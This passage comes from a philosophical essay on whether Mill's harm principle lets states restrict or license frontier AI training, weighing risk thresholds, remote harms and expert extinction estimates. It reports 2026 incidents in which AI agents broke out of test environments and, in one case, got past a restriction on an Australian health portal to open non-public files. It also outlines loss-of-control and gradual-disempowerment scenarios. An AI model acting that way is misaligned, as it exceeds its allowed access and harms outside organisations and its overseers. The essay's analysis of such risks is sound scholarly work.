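Anthropic attributes these breaches mainly to an operational mistake. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. This matters for blame, and perhaps for which precautions a law should require, but not for the jurisdiction question. Two of the three organisations learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

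It is less clear whether the Australian incident happened during training. In June an OpenAI agent was collecting figures on public health spending when it got past a restriction on the Medicare statistics portal and opened files that were not public. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* and Business Today's *OpenAI AI agent bypassed restrictions on Australian government health website* both refer to a training exercise and to an evaluation. The incident affected Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had not notified his government until 10 September (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

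Most of the confirmed damage to outsiders therefore came from testing, so these incidents are weaker evidence against training than they might seem. If testing alone were dangerous, a rule about secure testing would be the more natural response. But a developer can't responsibly train a powerful model and leave it untested, and when training involves reinforcement learning, the model is acting well before formal testing begins. A legislature can reasonably treat training and testing as one activity when it asks whether other people are affected. Training still concerns only the developer if the model never acts during the run, the machines are properly isolated, and nobody uses the result, but few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on such a run.

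### Intrusion and physical danger

Mill would count the intrusions as harm to others. A company has a right to control who enters its computer systems, and losing that control damages its interests even if the intruder takes little. The Medicare breach apparently exposed no patient's records, but the Australian government still had to set up a task force and begin a forensic investigation. This harm is modest compared with the disasters that supporters of a ban fear, and none of these accounts describes a physical injury. But an agent that entered a hospital's network or a power station's controls could cause one, and Mill allows the state to act on a probability of damage as well as on damage already done.

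### Lost jobs

Many people fear that advanced AI will take their work. Losing a livelihood is a loss, but it resembles the losses of people who lose out in competitive examinations or overcrowded professions. Mill thinks society should tolerate those losses, and that the people who suffer them have no legal or moral right to be spared.

A translator who loses her clients to an AI system is in much the same position as a coachman who lost his passengers to the railway. The developer has affected her interests, so society has jurisdiction, but on Mill's view society should normally allow the competition. Mill's exception for fraud, treachery and force would apply if, for example, the developer had trained its model on her work after promising not to, but not if it had only undercut her with a cheaper service.

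The comparison weakens as more workers are displaced. Mill tolerates such losses because open competition benefits people in general. A defeated candidate can usually sit another examination, and a coachman could look for different work. If AI systems took over most kinds of work within a few years, many people would have nowhere else to compete, and Mill's reason for tolerating their losses would no longer clearly apply. He would still have to compare a ban with other remedies. He remarks that conflicts of this kind often come from "bad social institutions", which suggests changing how income is shared before banning the technology. Fear of unemployment is therefore a weaker ground for restricting training than the danger of intrusion or injury.

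### Foreigners and later generations

Mill's principle doesn't limit the "others" who may be harmed to citizens of the same country. The United States could restrain an American developer to protect people in Australia, just as a town could stop a factory from poisoning a river that flows into the next county. But foreigners depend on a legislature they didn't elect. After the Medicare breach, Albanese could order an investigation at home and tell OpenAI's chief executive of his country's "extreme concern", as Cyprus Mail reports, but he could not withdraw the company's permission to train models in the United States. A legislature that counted only harm to its own voters would underestimate the effects of training, and its decision might look expedient only because it ignored most of the people affected.

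People who have not yet been born are even less able to object. Mill clearly thought we could wrong them. Late in *On Liberty*, he calls it "a moral crime" to bring a child into the world without a fair prospect of food and education, a crime against the child as well as against society. In book V, chapter XI of *Principles of Political Economy* (first published in 1848), he lists exceptions to his general rule that governments should leave economic life alone. One covers acts that people do purely for their own benefit but whose consequences reach indefinitely far, to the nation or to posterity, because only society as a whole can look after the interests of those affected.

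His example was the founding of colonies. He thought the first settlers' decisions about land would shape the societies that grew up after them, so he did not want to leave those decisions entirely to the settlers. The example is harder to accept today because he showed much less concern for the people already living there than for the colonies' future inhabitants. Still, the reasoning applies to developers who intend no harm. If a model's effects could last for generations, we cannot conclude that everyone with an interest in the matter has been considered just because its developer and present customers are content.

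This argument applies only if the effects last, and none of the incidents of 2026 has shown lasting effects. It would matter most if people gave AI systems control of important institutions and could not take it back, because their children would then live under an arrangement they had no part in choosing. In the case of human extinction, it is hard to say who is harmed when future people never come to exist. The state can act under Mill's principle without settling that question, because a disaster that ended humanity would also kill everyone then alive.

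## How likely must a disaster be before the state may act?

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence mainly fear a disaster that has never happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting past cases. In chapter IV of *On Liberty*, Mill says society may act on "a definite risk of damage", but he doesn't explain what makes a risk definite.

### What "definite" could mean

The word "definite" in Mill's phrase "definite risk of damage" could require a known probability, an identified mechanism, or an identified victim. Mill's examples count against requiring a probability or a victim. He would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, although nobody can say who will call for help that night and not get it, or how likely such a call is. The policeman differs from a man drunk at home because he has a duty to be fit for work, and anyone can see how harm could follow if he isn't. Mill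 would also put a special legal restriction on a man once convicted of violence while drunk, and penalise him for getting drunk again even if he then hurts nobody. One conviction is too little to calculate a rate from, but it is evidence that drink makes this man violent.

Mill therefore seems to want an identified mechanism and some evidence that it operates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him more strictly, as requiring "a substantial risk of imminent harm". "Substantial" fits the passage, but Mill does not mention imminence there. Imminence is a sensible rule of thumb, because a distant danger usually leaves time for warnings, further study or a milder law. The rule works badly when the last chance to prevent a harm comes long before the harm. For example, a developer can abandon a training run, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

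A developer might rely instead on Mill's contrast between definite risk and "merely contingent" injury, which breaches no specific duty to the public and hurts no "assignable individual" except the agent. The encyclopedia entry notes that this contrast makes taxation hard to justify, because one person's failure to pay costs everyone else so little that no assignable individual bears the loss. A small chance of death spread over the whole world differs from this case, despite the apparent similarity, because a disaster would kill particular people, whereas the loss from an unpaid tax stays thinly spread. Mill also tolerates contingent injury because it is an inconvenience "society can afford to bear", a description that does not fit mass death.

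Supporters of a ban worry most about loss of control, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this might happen. AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, until the systems far exceed human abilities. Because they can copy themselves, they might also outnumber people. If they then escaped human control, people might be unable to regain it. The paper also reports the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would slow the process.

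This account is more definite than a general unease about machines, and parts of it can be tested, but it is much less definite than the danger from blasting powder stored beside houses. People have seen powder explode and can describe every step.

### Feinberg's rules on risk

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who developed Mill's principle into a detailed guide for legislators, replaced the single word "definite" with a sliding scale. His rules in *Harm to Others* (1984) come to this:

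- The graver a possible harm, the less probable it needs to be to justify prohibiting the conduct.
- The more probable a harm, the less grave it needs to be.
- The greater the risk, taking gravity and probability together, the less reasonable it is to run it.
- The more valuable the dangerous conduct, to the person doing it and to others, the more reasonable it is to run the risk. If the conduct is extremely valuable, running the risk can be reasonable up to the point of clear and present danger.

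The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed "clear and present danger" as the test for restricting speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill would presumably have agreed with it. By Feinberg's last rule, society accepts more danger from speech because it values speech so highly, so a test that suits speech may be too lenient elsewhere. The same rule explains why the law lets an ambulance drive at a speed that would get a joyrider fined.

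Suppose one factory has a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that would kill 10 people, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million. The expected toll, calculated as for the powder shed, is:

- First factory: 1/10 × 10 = 1 expected death.
- Second factory: 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths.

If the two factories make equally useful goods, Feinberg's first rule makes the case for closing the second much stronger, even though an accident there is a thousand times less likely. A legislator who looked only at probability would close the first factory and leave the second open. Feinberg's last rule may justify keeping the second factory open if it makes the only vaccine against a disease that would otherwise kill thousands.

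Feinberg left such questions to the legislator's "own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas", in a passage from his book quoted in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt 1999). Expected deaths are still a useful guide, but by that measure the certain loss of 100 people is equal to a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a million, and reasonable people may think one is worse.

### Eight billion lives

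An AI disaster that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths if its probability is 0.01% and 800 million if it is 10%, a thousandfold difference that comes entirely from the probability.

Even though 800,000 deaths is already a terrible number, it matters which estimate is right, because a law would remove only part of the danger and would also do some harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing law would reduce the danger by a tenth but would also delay new medicines, causing one million deaths. If the original danger is 10%, the law prevents 80 million expected deaths and is clearly worth having, but if the danger is 0.01%, it prevents only 80,000 and does more harm than good. The deaths prevented equal the deaths caused when the probability is 0.125%, because a tenth of 0.125% of 8 billion is one million. Serious estimates of the danger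 fall on both sides of that figure.

People who quote these probabilities in favour of a licence also tend to overlook that the estimates usually concern AI as a whole, often over a century, whereas a licensing authority would decide about particular companies or training runs. If a total risk of 10% were spread evenly over 100 independent training runs, each run would carry a risk of about 0.1%, or roughly 8 million expected deaths. If the total were 0.01%, the risk per run would be about one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. The risk would not be spread evenly, however, since a run that repeats earlier ones presumably adds much less than one that goes well beyond them.

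### Where the probabilities come from

For the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. About 15% of those invited replied. The median respondent gave a probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents did not have to derive their estimates from a model or data.

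The survey also shows how much the answers depend on the question. Rendall and colleagues report that respondents estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. When Grace and her colleagues asked about the full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. A system that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the two answers should have been fairly close. Many experts now expect such systems much sooner than they did in 2023, which is another reason not to treat the old figures as settled.

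Later writers sometimes make the surveys sound more definite than they were. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also say that the same respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher, but that figure appears to come from a different survey, cited in the article's notes. Respondents to the 2022 survey judged only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, and someone can call an event plausible while thinking it very unlikely.

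The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method in 2022. It had subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events, exchange arguments over several months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. With 8 billion lives at stake, their estimates imply 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths, respectively.

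The institute later checked some of the group's short-term forecasts. One was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Systems from two companies did so that July. Both groups had underestimated the technology, the superforecasters by more. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk merely because they are better forecasters. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since a person can judge the speed of progress well without judging its dangers well.

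The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no probability of extinction. Its review of published research found in February 2026 that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. It concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working independently. This was before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments that summer. The report also describes a dilemma for governments. If they act on thin evidence, they may choose ineffective measures, but if they wait for more, they may leave people unprotected.

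Developers have produced evidence about what their models can do. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts gave an average score of 25% to plans by people with ordinary internet access and 63% to plans by people who also had the model's help. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, and it applied them as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company estimated the probability of an attack, and writing a good plan is much easier than carrying one out in a laboratory.

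The cyber evidence comes partly from real events. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic based this on its own usage records, so outsiders could not fully check it. In a later review of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found about one intrusion in every 23,500 test runs. That rate applies only to the models and conditions tested, but it is based on counted events, unlike any estimate of extinction risk.

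The evidence is therefore strongest for the smaller harms. Developers have observed intrusions and measured abilities that could contribute to an attack. A legislature can call the danger of further intrusions definite in almost any sense of the word. For extinction, it has an outline of the mechanism and some evidence about the early steps, but no reliable probability, because the estimates are personal judgements about a long chain of events, most of which have not happened.

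### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use the risk of human extinction to justify restricting AI development, because nobody can reliably estimate its probability. They say that estimates of this risk rest on personal judgement. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no similar cases to count. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physical theory and observation, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

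Personal judgement can be reliable when people make many forecasts and learn from the results, but this doesn't work for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If the first forecaster is right, the probability that none of the disasters happens is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So if none happened, an observer still could not confidently say that the first forecaster had exaggerated. With only one possible disaster, an observer learns almost nothing from the fact that it hasn't happened yet.

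Narayanan and Kapoor combine this with a principle of legitimate government, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops someone from publishing a model, it owes that person an explanation they can examine, and "several experts feel that the risk is 5%" hardly meets that standard. Mill would probably have had some sympathy, because he distrusted governments that offered their own opinion instead of a reason. But his harm principle does not require evidence that everyone affected could accept.

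In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and argue that it will change society over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology and learn to use it safely. People would have time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong, and research to reduce uncertainty. They oppose confining powerful models to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of those companies would then affect everyone who depends on it.

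Nobody should treat a risk estimate of 0.01% or 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't follow that the state should proceed as if the danger were zero. A developer who wants to train a much more powerful system relies on the belief that the run is safe enough, which reasonable people can also reject. If the state may never act on a disputed belief, the developer can go ahead on the basis of one, and third parties bear the consequences. Mill would accept this if the conduct concerned only the developer, but when it may kill other people, both the developer and the third parties are asking the state to rely on something nobody can prove.

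The incidents of 2026 don't settle the question either. They show that developers can lose control of a model in small ways earlier than a reader of the 2025 essay might have expected. But they did no lasting damage, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience. Their advice is strongest as a test for particular laws. A rule requiring secure isolation during training is worth having whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.01%, because it also prevents intrusions. The case for a permanent ban depends much more on that probability.

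### Precaution without a probability

Other writers think the state may act on a grave danger even when nobody can give its probability. This view is usually called the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong form of it in *Laws of Fear* (2005), because there are often dangers in every option. A country that gives up nuclear power to be safe may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. Someone who must avoid every possible danger therefore cannot act, even though doing nothing is no safer.

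Sunstein keeps a narrower rule, the anti-catastrophe principle, for catastrophic dangers whose probabilities people cannot estimate. Under this rule, a legislature should identify each option's worst possible outcome and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that it should look for cheap ways to do this and consider who bears the cost. If people can estimate the probabilities, he prefers to weigh the expected costs and benefits.

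The principle meets Narayanan and Kapoor's objection because it does not depend on the numbers they distrust. Its weakness is that anyone can invent a catastrophe. If a neighbour claims that your piano practice might destroy the world, you cannot assign a probability to that either, and the worst outcome of stopping is better than the worst outcome of playing on. To deal with this problem, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) for choosing by worst outcomes only when four conditions hold: reliable probabilities are not available, the options that precaution rules out have unacceptable outcomes, people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the outcomes under discussion are realistic.

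Loss of control meets two of Gardiner's conditions, since reliable probabilities are lacking and human extinction is unacceptable. Whether the outcome is realistic depends on the disputed mechanism, though escaped agents and the use of AI in AI research make it harder to dismiss than the monster. The condition about gains is the hardest for a ban to meet, because many people care a great deal about what advanced AI might bring. Someone with an incurable disease, for example, would not regard a new treatment as a small bonus. A measure that gives up little, such as a short delay for testing, meets the conditions more easily than a permanent prohibition.

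Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states have a duty to regulate. Their premise is that experts generally agree the risk of extinction is not zero but disagree about its size. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, under which a state should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, if delay might do irreversible harm. They then apply it to the right to life in human rights law, which in their view obliges states to act before people die.

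In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living nearby. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the state had violated the right to life, and that states must regulate dangerous activities, including through licensing and supervision. The state could be liable without knowing in advance which residents would die. But experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier, and how it could explode was well understood. The case therefore supports a duty to act on a definite risk more clearly than on one whose mechanism is disputed. It also doesn't bind the United States, which is outside the court's jurisdiction.

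The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the risk isn't zero, since that is true of almost every risk. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Even if their argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate, which a state might satisfy with testing rules rather than a prohibition. Unlike their principle, Mill's alone never obliges a state to act, though Mill might reach the same conclusion on grounds of expediency.

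### Does any risk at all count?

If a state may act without knowing how probable a disaster is, it is unclear what the harm principle still forbids. Harcourt raised a similar worry in 1999. He observed that people who wanted to restrict drinking, pornography or loitering had stopped calling these things immoral and begun calling them harmful. In November 1998, for example, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their bars and liquor stores, and Mayor Richard Daley defended the policy by talking about home values, children and the elderly. Harcourt concluded that the harm principle had collapsed because of its own success. Since almost any activity does some harm to someone, the principle no longer excluded anything, and it gave legislators no way to compare one harm with another.

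Harcourt was writing about moral offences, but his objection is even more serious for risks. A critic of bars at least had to point to a crime or a falling house price. If a possible harm is enough, someone can object to a chemistry lesson because a pupil might one day make a bomb. Bowen and other philosophers dispute whether a risk is itself a harm, but the objection holds even if it isn't, because Mill allows coercion to prevent harm and every risk is a risk of some harm.

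Harcourt considers the reply that people should examine claims of harm more strictly, as he had done when he reanalysed a study used to support the theory that minor disorder leads to serious crime. He doubts that such scrutiny can save the harm principle, because people's other values affect how readily they accept that a harm matters. He thinks Mill's own principle kept its force only because Mill combined it with an ideal of human self-development.

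Harcourt is right that the harm principle cannot decide between two serious claims of harm, but Mill never claimed that it could. He left such conflicts to the question of expediency. Feinberg advised asking how vital each interest is to the people who have it, how far other interests support it, and what its moral quality is. A bystander's interest in staying alive is more vital than a company's interest in launching its product this year, but a patient's interest in a cure may be as vital as the bystander's.

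The principle still rules out some common arguments for restricting AI, however popular they are. A legislature that followed Mill could not ban a system on the grounds that adults waste their evenings talking to it, or that most voters find the idea of a thinking machine repulsive.

The word "definite" also limits what the state may do about real dangers. The state should be able to explain how the particular conduct it wants to restrain could lead to the harm, and point to evidence for the main steps. It should also drop the restriction if that evidence turns out to be wrong. A training run that repeated GPT-4 would exceed the Sanders and Casar threshold, but people have used that model since 2023 without any disaster of the kind the bill's supporters fear. That record gives a developer planning such a run a good answer to the claim of a definite risk, but a developer planning to go far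 beyond every existing system has no such record.

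## May a developer be stopped because of what others, or the model, would do?

A legislature that calls a danger definite must be able to trace how the training run would lead to the injury. Some of the damage in 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing their models, but usually the injury comes only after somebody releases the model, steals it or uses it to commit a crime, or after the model itself does something its developer never intended. Legal philosophers call this a remote harm, meaning one that follows from the first act only through later choices or events, as when a burglar uses a crowbar that a hardware shop sold him.

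Mill's best-known sentence leaves open whether the person society restrains must be the one who would do the harm. A developer can therefore object that a licensing law would restrain it for other people's wrongs.

### Two readings of Mill, and one in between

The philosopher D. G. Brown argued in 1972 that Mill's harm principle lets the state restrict a person's conduct only if that conduct harms somebody else. David Lyons replied in 1979 that the state may restrict any conduct if doing so prevents harm to others. Lyons's prevention reading explains some duties that Mill plainly accepts, such as giving evidence in court or saving a drowning stranger. To explain the duty to rescue on his causation reading, Brown has to say that a bystander who stays on the bank causes the stranger's death by doing nothing. Mill does say that people can cause evil by inaction, but as Saunders observes in *J.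 S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, we might ordinarily say that the bystander merely allowed the death.

Saunders thinks a sensible version of the causation reading would cover acts that only risk harm, and harmless acts of a type that tends to cause harm. The state therefore wouldn't have to wait for an injury or examine every act separately.

Mark Tunick defended a narrower form of the causation reading in 2024. He holds that the state may coerce only the proximate cause of a harm, which is roughly the last person whose free choice led to it. Part of his evidence is Mill's testimony to a Royal Commission on the Contagious Diseases Acts of 1866 and 1869, which placed restrictions on prostitutes to try to limit sexually transmitted disease. Mill objected that the women's clients were the ones who infected innocent people. Tunick infers that Mill would not let the state coerce the women, since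 a client's free choice came between them and the harm. If Tunick is right, developers have a strong defence against any law that rests on what criminals might do with a model.

Saunders reads the same testimony differently. Mill told the commission that if the state examined anyone, it should examine men as well as women, and that if it examined only one sex, it should be the men. He was objecting to a law that singled the women out, and that objection doesn't imply that the state may never coerce them. Expediency could explain why he preferred to target the men, since he thought the examinations more degrading for women and feared that official inspection would look like approval of prostitution.

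Mill also supported acting against people other than the one who directly does the harm. In *On Liberty* he allows the law to punish someone who instigates the killing of a tyrant, if an overt act follows and has a probable connection with the instigation. He would also punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, even though burglars would commit any resulting theft. In an 1868 letter he called for much greater efforts against receivers of stolen goods, arguing that professional thieves could not exist without them.

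These examples are good evidence against Tunick's version, but they don't establish Lyons's. Saunders points out that they also fit a middle reading, taken from Samuel LaSelva (1988), on which the state may interfere with anyone who is "part of the sequence of events that results in harm". Nor do the examples show how far Mill would go with an innocent supplier. An instigator encourages the crime and a receiver usually knows that the goods are stolen, whereas a developer may not have known what a criminal was planning. The sale of poisons is a closer comparison. Mill would let the law require sellers to record each buyer. He accepted that burden on honest shopkeepers because of what a few customers might do, but it is much lighter than needing permission to make the poison.

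### A theft, an altered copy and an escape

A criminal group might steal a model from a developer's servers and use it to shut down a city's water pumps. On Tunick's reading, the state may act against the thieves because they chose to steal the model and attack the city, but it may not restrict training to thwart them. On the middle reading, the state may restrict the developer because it made the tool the thieves used. On Lyons's reading, the state may restrict the developer if doing so would prevent attacks.

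An open-weight model can be misused without being stolen. Suppose a company buys technical support for such a model, strips out its safeguards and uses the altered copy to defraud pensioners. That company is the proximate cause, so again only the two wider readings apply to the developer. A rule about training is harder to defend here than in the case of theft, because the developer separately decided to publish the model and the state could restrict publication instead. Under Mill's test of expediency, that smaller restraint would be preferable if it were equally effective.

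When a developer loses control of a model, no thief or dishonest buyer comes between the developer and the people harmed. Suppose a developer tells a model to look for weaknesses in a test network, and the model breaks out and disables a hospital's computers. Tunick's reading excuses an earlier person when a later one freely chooses to do harm. Because no later person does so here, the developer is the proximate cause, and all three readings allow the state to restrain it.

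| What happens | Tunick: proximate cause only | LaSelva: anyone in the causal chain | Lyons: anyone whose restraint prevents harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves use a stolen model in an attack | Thieves only | Thieves and developer | Thieves, developer and people outside the chain |
| A buyer alters an open-weight model and commits fraud | Buyer only | Buyer and developer | Buyer, developer and people outside the chain |
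| A model acts against its developer's intentions | Developer | Developer | Developer and people outside the chain |

The developer might reply that the model made the choice. Duff and Marshall's *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (2015) discusses a man who leaves a gun in his car, where somebody may steal it. They note that if a young child takes it, we can't so readily shift responsibility from the owner. Saunders makes a similar point about Mill's example of a speaker who stirs up a mob outside a corn dealer's house. If the rioters are too excited to be responsible for their actions, the speaker is the proximate cause. A model resembles the child more than an adult thief, since nobody can put it on trial or make it pay damages. The developer also has more influence over the model than the gun owner has over the child, because training shapes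 how the model tends to behave.

The developer also can't escape responsibility by blaming people who failed to step in, such as a cloud company that left the machines running after an alarm. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025) discusses the legal theorist A. P. Simester's view that a failure to act can be a cause of harm but cannot relieve someone else of causal responsibility for it. On that view, the cloud company may share responsibility for the harm, but the developer is still responsible too.

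A better defence is that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. Duff and Marshall call a harm direct only if it happens without further human actions or unforeseeable events. Since the incidents of 2026, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could foresee a model breaking out of a test environment and entering somebody's computers. The developer can still claim this about stranger behaviour, and more plausibly about the long series of events that might end in human extinction. Even without a human wrongdoer, it is still difficult to show that the risk of extinction is definite.

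The middle reading and Lyons's reading differ only over people outside the causal chain. A legislature might stop the training runs of a developer that has excellent security and will never release its model, merely because a rule without exceptions is easier to enforce. On Lyons's reading, this is permissible if it prevents harm elsewhere. On the other readings, it is permissible only if the run belongs to a type that tends to cause harm, so the answer depends largely on how the legislature describes the type. A compute threshold, for example, describes a broader type than a rule limited to systems of unprecedented capability.

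### When the harm is fairly the developer's business

The middle reading also covers too many people. The causal chain behind a stolen model includes the firm that designed the chips, the power company and the professors who taught the engineers. The legal philosopher Andreas von Hirsch proposed a stricter test in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996). He asked whether we can fairly impute a remote harm to the person who acted first, that is, whether that person was responsible for avoiding it.

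Von Hirsch later developed the test in a book with Simester. Ferzan's review of the book, *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013), sets out their method. They first weigh the risk against the value of the conduct, much as Feinberg did. But they think even a high probability of harm is not enough when the harm depends on somebody else's choice, because people have a right to be treated as separate individuals who are responsible for their own actions. The person being restricted must have some "normative involvement" in the other person's wrong. Advocating a crime or advising on how to commit it counts as involvement, but merely being imitated does not.

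For people who supply products, Simester and von Hirsch look at the product's core function. Cars have legitimate uses, so a dealer isn't involved in a bank robber's getaway, but military flamethrowers have no such uses. In borderline cases they would also require the supplier to intend the criminal use. Von Hirsch (2014), in *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory*, adds that neither this intention nor awareness of the consequences is always necessary. The test is how far the supplier's conduct supports the later wrongdoer's choice. He thinks Harcourt overlooked this limit in concluding that the harm principle excluded almost nothing.

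In *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms*, Baker applies a similar test to begging. Some supporters of the "broken windows" theory want to punish people who beg quietly, on the grounds that criminals take their presence as a sign that nobody polices the area. Baker considers this unfair because the beggar has no part in the criminals' decisions.

By this test, a developer is not responsible for what thieves do with a stolen model, since it gave their crime no support. It is usually not responsible for altered copies of an open-weight model either, because people use general-purpose models mainly for ordinary work such as writing and programming, which makes the models more like cars than flamethrowers. The developer would be responsible if it trained a model specifically to write malicious software, or advertised how easily buyers could remove its safeguards.

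The core-function test suits objects with one main use. A general-purpose model could help one chemist develop a vaccine and another make a toxin, and the number of honest users doesn't reduce the harm the second chemist can do. Ferzan also thinks that Simester and von Hirsch take too narrow a view of when one person may be responsible for another's conduct. She makes a similar criticism of the criminal law, whose complicity rules generally require a purpose to help. A prisoner who hands another inmate a knife, knowing what the inmate will do with it, can therefore escape liability. A developer that publishes its model's parameters after its own tests show that the model gives real help with biological weapons is in much the same position, and it would be odd to say that it had no responsibility for a later attack.

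Duff and Marshall consider whether a gun owner has a civic responsibility to think about how his conduct might help others to do harm. Because people disagree about what precautions this would involve, a prudent legislator will write detailed rules about who may own a gun, how to store it and when the owner needs a licence. These rules restrict some people who would have been safe without them. A legal alcohol limit for drivers does the same, since a few people can drive safely above it.

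Duff and Marshall think such rules can still be justified, because they separate the decision to regulate from the decision to punish. The state has reason to regulate an activity if doing so will efficiently prevent harm, even if some of the restricted conduct is harmless. Someone who then breaks a justified rule does wrong by breaking it, whether or not he endangers anybody. This account suits a licence for AI training better than von Hirsch's test does. The state would only be requiring the developer to follow a rule that protects other people, so it would not have to blame the developer for a terrorist's future crime.

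Ferzan doubts that the state can justify punishing someone it knows to have been safe, even if a broad law that catches harmless people is the best a legislature can write. Her objection would have some force against the prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill if a developer could prove that its unlicensed run had endangered nobody. Duff and Marshall consider letting expert drivers earn an exemption from some traffic rules by passing a test, although they admit that the test would be a burden too. A training licence works similarly, because a developer can get permission by demonstrating adequate precautions, but under a prohibition proof of safety makes no difference.

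Sometimes the harm depends on the developer's own later choice. A company might say it should be free to train a dangerous model because it may decide not to use or release the model. Simester and von Hirsch have some sympathy with this kind of argument. They think forbidding a harmless act because the person might later be tempted into a harmful one treats a competent adult like a child. Ferzan gives the objection more weight than they do, but she would let the state stop someone who intends a crime and has begun to act on that intention. Most developers don't intend a crime, so her exception would not cover them.

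The company's argument works only if whether the model causes harm depends entirely on the company's later decision. It fails if the model can cause damage during training, or if thieves can take the finished model even when the company is firmly resolved not to release it. The argument also rests on respect for an individual's capacity for self-control, which a company with investors and competitors can only partly claim.

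### Harms that no single developer causes

Some harms arise only when many people do the same thing. Feinberg called them accumulative harms. Duff and Marshall give the example of throwing rubbish into a river, which threatens health only when many people do it.

Suppose that a river can safely carry 100 kilograms of waste a day, and that fifty households each dump 3 kilograms into it, making 150. If one household stops, the total falls to 147 and the water is still unsafe, so each household can truthfully say that its own waste makes no difference. A limit of 2 kilograms per household would cut the total to 100 and make the river safe.

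The prevention reading easily justifies the limit, because the limit prevents harm. The causation reading can also allow it, since every household contributes directly to the pollution, if only slightly. In chapter IV of *On Liberty*, Mill adds that each person owes a fair share "of the labours and sacrifices incurred for defending the society" and its members from injury. Restricting one household is therefore justified by its share in a common effort, not by the tiny effect of its own waste. Feinberg thought that a legislature had to decide how much total pollution to permit and divide that amount among polluters before it could say which of them were doing wrong.

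If every large training run carried its own small chance of disaster, this reasoning would be unnecessary, because each run would endanger people by itself. It becomes necessary for a slower danger, in which no single model does anything disastrous. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies in this way:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.
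2. As AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work, firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Governments come under similar pressure from rival states.
3. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue.
4. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For example, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

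Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system does what its owner asks. People could eventually lose the ability to direct resources to their own needs, and might not even survive.

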